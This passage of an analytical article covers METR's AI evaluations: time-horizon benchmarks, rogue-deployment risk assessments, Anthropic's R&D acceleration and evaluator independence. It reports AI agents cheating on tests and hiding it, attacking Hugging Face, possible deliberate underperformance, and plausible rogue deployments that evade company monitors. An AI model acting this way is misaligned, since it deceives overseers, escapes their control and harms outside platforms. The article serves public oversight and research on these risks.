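Longer tasks are expensive to add because people have to complete them to establish how long they take. Two successful timings for each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, more than METR spent on the whole original study. Failed attempts would add to that, and about half the attempts at METR's longer tasks failed. In its January 2026 task set, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes predicting human times from models' performance, which would be cheaper than running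 a new human study for each benchmark. However, the scale would then depend partly on the models it is used to measure.

Money might not solve the problem, because a very long task may be a collection of smaller ones. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully split the work of debugging one failing test, since each step depends on the last. A month-long software project does divide into parts, and a project lasting years nearly always should. If so, an agent that reliably completes two-week tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size, with other agents assigning the work and keeping records. She doubts this will fully work, because dividing a project that cleanly is itself a long and difficult job. A colleague has suggested measuring how long a task takes a whole team.

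METR is also trying a measure that doesn't require tasks beyond the model's ability. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a METR pilot study that randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to make the same model-training program run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the other group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The result covers only one task, and METR published it as an unpolished note.

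### Work without a checkable answer

Most of METR's tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score them. Developers can train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning, using the automatic score as the reward. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to verify. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the time horizons differed greatly. It also found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

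The November 2026 update included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed evaluations, which METR's staff scored. In another, models rated philosophical arguments, and did so less well than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, states that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The same article quotes METR as rating newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true only if a design can pass METR's bar without being useful. Even if none of the designs were useful, models are getting better at this work, and Kinniment and colleagues report improvement on hard-to-score tasks more generally.

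The gap looks larger in companies' own work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared data on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google with horizons that forecasters had extrapolated from METR's chart. One extrapolation for September 2026 gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. OpenAI's internal figure was about 12 minutes, 133 times smaller.

This is good evidence against using the chart to predict how much of a researcher's job AI can do. It is weaker evidence that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, since Naam's comparison uses estimates derived from other benchmark scores. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to impossible tasks, an objection Naam discusses. If more than a fifth of the jobs employees give a model are impossible, no model can succeed 80% of the time.

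### The critique in Transformer

In *Against the METR graph*, an essay in the AI publication Transformer, Nathan Witkin argues that the benchmark is too flawed to support any meaningful conclusion. The messier half of the longer tasks is the most like real work, and no model in the original study succeeded at more than 30% of it. He also estimates that about a third of the HCAST tasks had public solutions, which models may have seen in training.

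He mainly criticizes METR's measurements of how long tasks take people. METR recruited mostly through its employees' professional contacts and got roughly three successful timings per task. It paid people by the hour, so slower workers earned more unless they won a bonus for speed. The workers also lacked context. When METR timed people on repairs to its own code, its regular engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors, so a "five-hour" task might take the right expert one hour.

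METR did not comment to Transformer before publication, but it has addressed much of this elsewhere. It agrees that its task times are probably longer than an expert would need, and recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on them. METR's earlier argument about tenfold errors also applies, because making every time too long by the same factor does not change the doubling time.

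Witkin replies that the errors probably aren't uniform. Experts might save little time on very short tasks and a lot on long ones, in which case real progress is slower than the chart suggests. That is right in principle, but the effect may be moderate. Suppose experts need one minute for the one-minute tasks but only one hour for the five-hour tasks. Going from the first to the second then requires 5.9 doublings instead of 8.2, and a seven-month doubling time becomes a little under ten months, which is noticeably slower but still more than a doubling every year.

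He also complains that METR's error bars leave out uncertainty about the human times, and expects that uncertainty to be enormous. The blogger ErnestScribbler (November 2026) included it in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the confidence intervals for individual horizons widened by only 14%. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis did not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and progress look slower.

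Witkin is right that METR shouldn't describe these figures as the time "humans" take to do the tasks, and that a single model's horizon deserves little trust. But his stronger conclusion, that the chart is nearly worthless, doesn't fit the reanalysis.

### What governments can do with a time horizon

The chart already reaches policymakers. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a broad review of the science of AI capabilities and risks. Forecasters also rely on it. Witkin quotes the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI timelines, calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

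Time horizons are most useful in governance for planning ahead. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about threefold between assessments six months apart. If a company needs a year to build stronger security, its models' horizon will have grown tenfold by the time it finishes. A policy that waits for clear danger before starting that work will therefore be late, and a regulator can see this without knowing any single model's horizon precisely.

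But a time horizon can't show whether a particular system is dangerous. It averages over software tasks, while a threshold for biological weapons concerns one narrow kind of help, which even a weak agent might give. The 50% success rate used to define it also isn't tied to any level of harm. A criminal who can try ten times may accept a 23% chance of success, since ten independent attempts would work at least once about 93% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because models tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly. An AI system trying to deceive its developer over many steps, however, might have to make no mistakes at all.

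The horizon also doesn't determine what protections a system needs. Two models with the same horizon can differ in how easily someone could steal them, how closely their developers watch them, and whether they tend to act against instructions. A law could require a pause at a horizon of 40 hours, but lawmakers would still have to show what a model at that level could do and why existing safeguards wouldn't stop it.

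METR uses evidence other than time horizons when it judges whether models have crossed a capability threshold. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which considered an early warning threshold for automated research, drew on extensive non-public data from inside Anthropic.

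## Assessments inside AI companies

Barnes had warned in 2023 that companies would eventually be unable to argue that their models were safe because they weren't capable of anything dangerous. Once a model can probably do something dangerous, an evaluator needs to know whether it would try, and whether the people running it would notice and stop it. That depends on how a company trains its models, what it lets them do on its own systems and how closely it watches them, most of which companies keep private. Over about a year, METR therefore moved from testing single models before release to assessing the companies that build them.

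### From GPT-5 to whole companies

The change began with METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. A low score is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could, so METR had an AI system review GPT-5's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also exposed many cases of cheating.

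Written reasoning can mislead too. For instance, training may have taught a model to write what reviewers like to see, and an outsider can't rule that out from transcripts alone. METR therefore gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions. The answers made METR more confident in the scores and the monitoring, but part of the case for safety then depended on OpenAI's word. METR expected that extending the approach to much stronger models would take considerable work. Reading a model's reasoning has since become less dependable. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason in ways people couldn't fully understand (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

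In October 2025 METR (2025) reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic itself argued that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible, whether its own staff or its customers were using them. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions. In its November 2025 progress report, METR (2025) announced plans to assess each company "as an entity" and combine the results into a public judgement on whether the industry poses a significant near-term risk of loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can readily stop them.

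One advantage of assessing a whole company is that the assessment can cover models before they are released. Staff may use a model for months before the public can, and some models are never released, so a test before each release can miss the period when the most capable system is already in use.

### Means, motive and opportunity

METR tried the new approach in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and told METR how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on what METR could disclose, and published the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* in May.

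METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means covers the harmful actions the agents could take, motive covers whether they might attempt them, and opportunity covers whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards.

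METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against efforts to find and stop it. Barnes's old argument no longer covered small rogue deployments, though it still held for highly robust ones. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

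The word "plausibly" leaves readers unsure how likely such a deployment was. The judgement about opportunity is easier to check, because testers can attack a company's monitoring. METR and Redwood Research later did this at OpenAI for three weeks and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, as it stood in July. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), OpenAI says it has patched the ones affecting its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

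### How fast is Anthropic improving its models?

METR's most detailed study of a single company examined the risk that AI might speed up the research that produces more powerful AI. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff working inside the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They neither requested nor received access to the company's unreleased models.

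The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends on how METR does the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR said the 1.4 could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and said that a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

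According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the scores of unreleased models rule out the possibility that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The public models alone are consistent with that possibility, so an outsider could easily have missed the change in pace. This is good evidence that assessments inside companies can find things that public testing can't.

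METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not the cause. It thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to the first increase in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life".

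In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers it significant that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but the public has to take that finding largely on trust because of the redactions.

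### What a doubling implies

Cotra, who works at METR but neither took part in this study nor saw the unredacted version, argued that researchers must be getting far more than twice as much done. In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the reasoning begins with the fact that better algorithms are only one source of progress. Take the illustration in Anthropic's policy, in which computing power and algorithms each improve models threefold in a normal year. Doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain. If computing power still contributes only threefold, algorithms have to supply the rest:

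81 / 3 = 27 = 3³

That is three years of algorithmic progress in one year. Cotra estimates a range of two to three times the old rate, to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and how much of it is due to AI.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumed that labour and experiments matter equally:

algorithmic progress ∝ labour^½ × experiment compute^½

If computing power for experiments stays the same, doubling progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Because ideas also get harder to find, she settled on a speed-up of perhaps tenfold for the researchers themselves. This is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

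Cotra calls the figure very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the exponents. If labour had an exponent of 0.7 instead of a half, tripling progress would take only about five times as much labour. The figure's agreement with the staff's own estimates adds little support. When METR (2026) reviewed the research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it objected that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion.

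### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

The exact speed matters because a doubling of the pace, if plausibly due to AI, would cross a threshold in Anthropic's responsible scaling policy.

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 stated that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

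METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed low catastrophic risk. It also thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, which is compatible with low risk because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. By November, Anthropic had written in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, though Cotra thought it already had.

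Unlike the ambiguous tests for biological weapons, METR's study produced a number, and people still disagree about which side of the line it falls on. METR compared recent progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If the average was unusually slow, METR's method overstates the acceleration, as METR acknowledged. The share due to AI matters as well. One simple reading of METR's 80% is that AI accounts for that share of the extra speed:

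1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

On that reading, AI alone would not have doubled the pace. But under the policy, the doubling need only be plausibly attributable to AI, and a reader could reasonably say that it is.

Anthropic makes these choices itself and, as with its other thresholds, has a reason to prefer the lower answer. Changing the rule would help more than improving the estimate. If the threshold applied whenever the company couldn't rule out a doubling, METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would trigger it. Anthropic acted on that principle when it activated ASL-3 in 2025. Such a rule would produce more false alarms, which do more harm if an alarm can delay a model.

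### Evidence before verification

In 2026, proposals to slow AI development had led to much discussion of outside evaluators who would verify that companies kept their promises. In September Cotra argued, again speaking for herself, that this was premature. Her essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) points out that companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and models may simply have learned to do well on existing alignment tests.

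Cotra thinks shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and internationally, will probably be necessary. But the people writing them first have to know what the risks are now, what companies do about them and how well those measures work. She therefore wants evaluators to work more like scientists, forming hypotheses and looking for evidence, than like auditors checking a company's claims against a list. This changes the order of METR's 2023 plan, in which evaluators would set a threshold and companies would promise to act on it.

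She also wants evaluators to publish as much of the evidence as they can, a principle she calls evidence transparency. Companies would learn in usable detail what their competitors do, which is hard to arrange privately. Scientists outside the industry, who gain much less from going fast, could help write standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

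The strongest objection to this is Anthropic's reason for its redactions, that detailed evidence about what speeds up AI research would also help rivals. This repeats the 2023 dispute over publishing agent results, but the stakes are higher because the evidence now concerns a leading company's research methods. Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to withhold some things, and the November assessment, six weeks after her essay, shows how much that can be. The redactions included METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, so even Cotra had to rely on her colleagues' judgement.

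### The Hugging Face investigation

METR came much closer to her standard in August 2026, when it published an investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation in July. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. The report included an appendix on METR's methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra, one of the investigators, thought a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could.

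The findings reached Congress within weeks. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, reported that Cotra was due to brief senators from both parties on 16 September. On 30 September Painter, by then METR's president, testified to a Senate subcommittee. In his written statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), he called it critical that policymakers have reliable, factual information about what people have observed AI systems do. He told the senators that the agents had found ways to cheat on the tests and then spent days trying to hide it, and that the attack was "just an offshoot" of this more ambitious effort.

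Painter mainly recommended more public disclosure of what frontier models can do and of incidents involving them, according to Krishnan (2026) in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. Senator Andy Kim shared the concern, worrying that companies may never report many incidents. Disclosure is a modest request that fits Cotra's view that the evidence has to come first, and it doesn't require agreement on a capability threshold.

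The senators drew different conclusions from the same facts. Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, wanted developers to pay for damage their systems cause, which wouldn't require predicting what a model might do. Gary Peters and Joni Ernst worried that slowing down would help China. Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which tightly restricts the internet, would let rogue agents operate freely. Good evidence about one incident gave the senators something concrete to debate, but they couldn't use it to predict how China would respond to American limits.

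### Is METR independent enough?

METR can investigate a company only with that company's permission, and the terms have varied.

| Work | What the company could do |
|---|---|
| Some earlier evaluation reports | Review the report and withhold approval |
| Frontier Risk Report (May 2026) | Withdraw without explanation before approving disclosures, and redact or anonymise its own non-public information, but not block the report |
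| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section (October 2026) | Veto publication or redact any part |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed (November 2026) | Redact any non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had |
| Employee-like access at Anthropic (announced October 2026) | Require narrow redactions, but not veto a report |

The formal rights are a poor guide to how much the public learned. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, but it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). That review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal risk report. An evaluator that sees more confidential information has more to leave out, and the far deeper study of research speed was published without most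 of its best evidence.

METR has acknowledged subtler pressures. It let companies withdraw from the Frontier Risk Report without public disclosure, partly to protect its relationships with them, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and left. It was slow to object to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. One reader of the summary commented, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR stands by its conclusions but wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

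METR and Anthropic also have close personal ties. Karnofsky, who advised ARC Evals in 2023, led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy. During the study of research speed, a member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Partway through the same study, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

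METR took no payment from Anthropic for the study but accepted free use of the company's models. METR says on its home page that several AI companies have given it such access, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. The amount of free access may not matter, but permission to work inside the companies does. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes financial and operational independence from the assessed company among its criteria for evaluators. METR meets the financial criterion fairly well, but operational independence is harder to achieve when the company under assessment controls the evidence.

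METR's published judgements are the best evidence that it has stayed independent under these pressures. It found Anthropic's February case inadequate, and in November it contradicted the company's public position on a commercially important threshold. An evaluator that had lost its independence would have little reason to do either. But readers can't see the claims METR decided not to make, and a wish to keep good relations would affect those decisions most.

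The October terms remove Anthropic's veto and give a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR had begun its study of research speed two months before Anthropic announced the terms, so that study isn't a fair test of how narrow the new redactions will be. The arrangement is still voluntary. Mowshowitz was willing to accept the redactions in order to get a report at all, but wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full version. That would give lawmakers the redacted evidence without the company's consent, though outside scientists would see it only if Congress published it.
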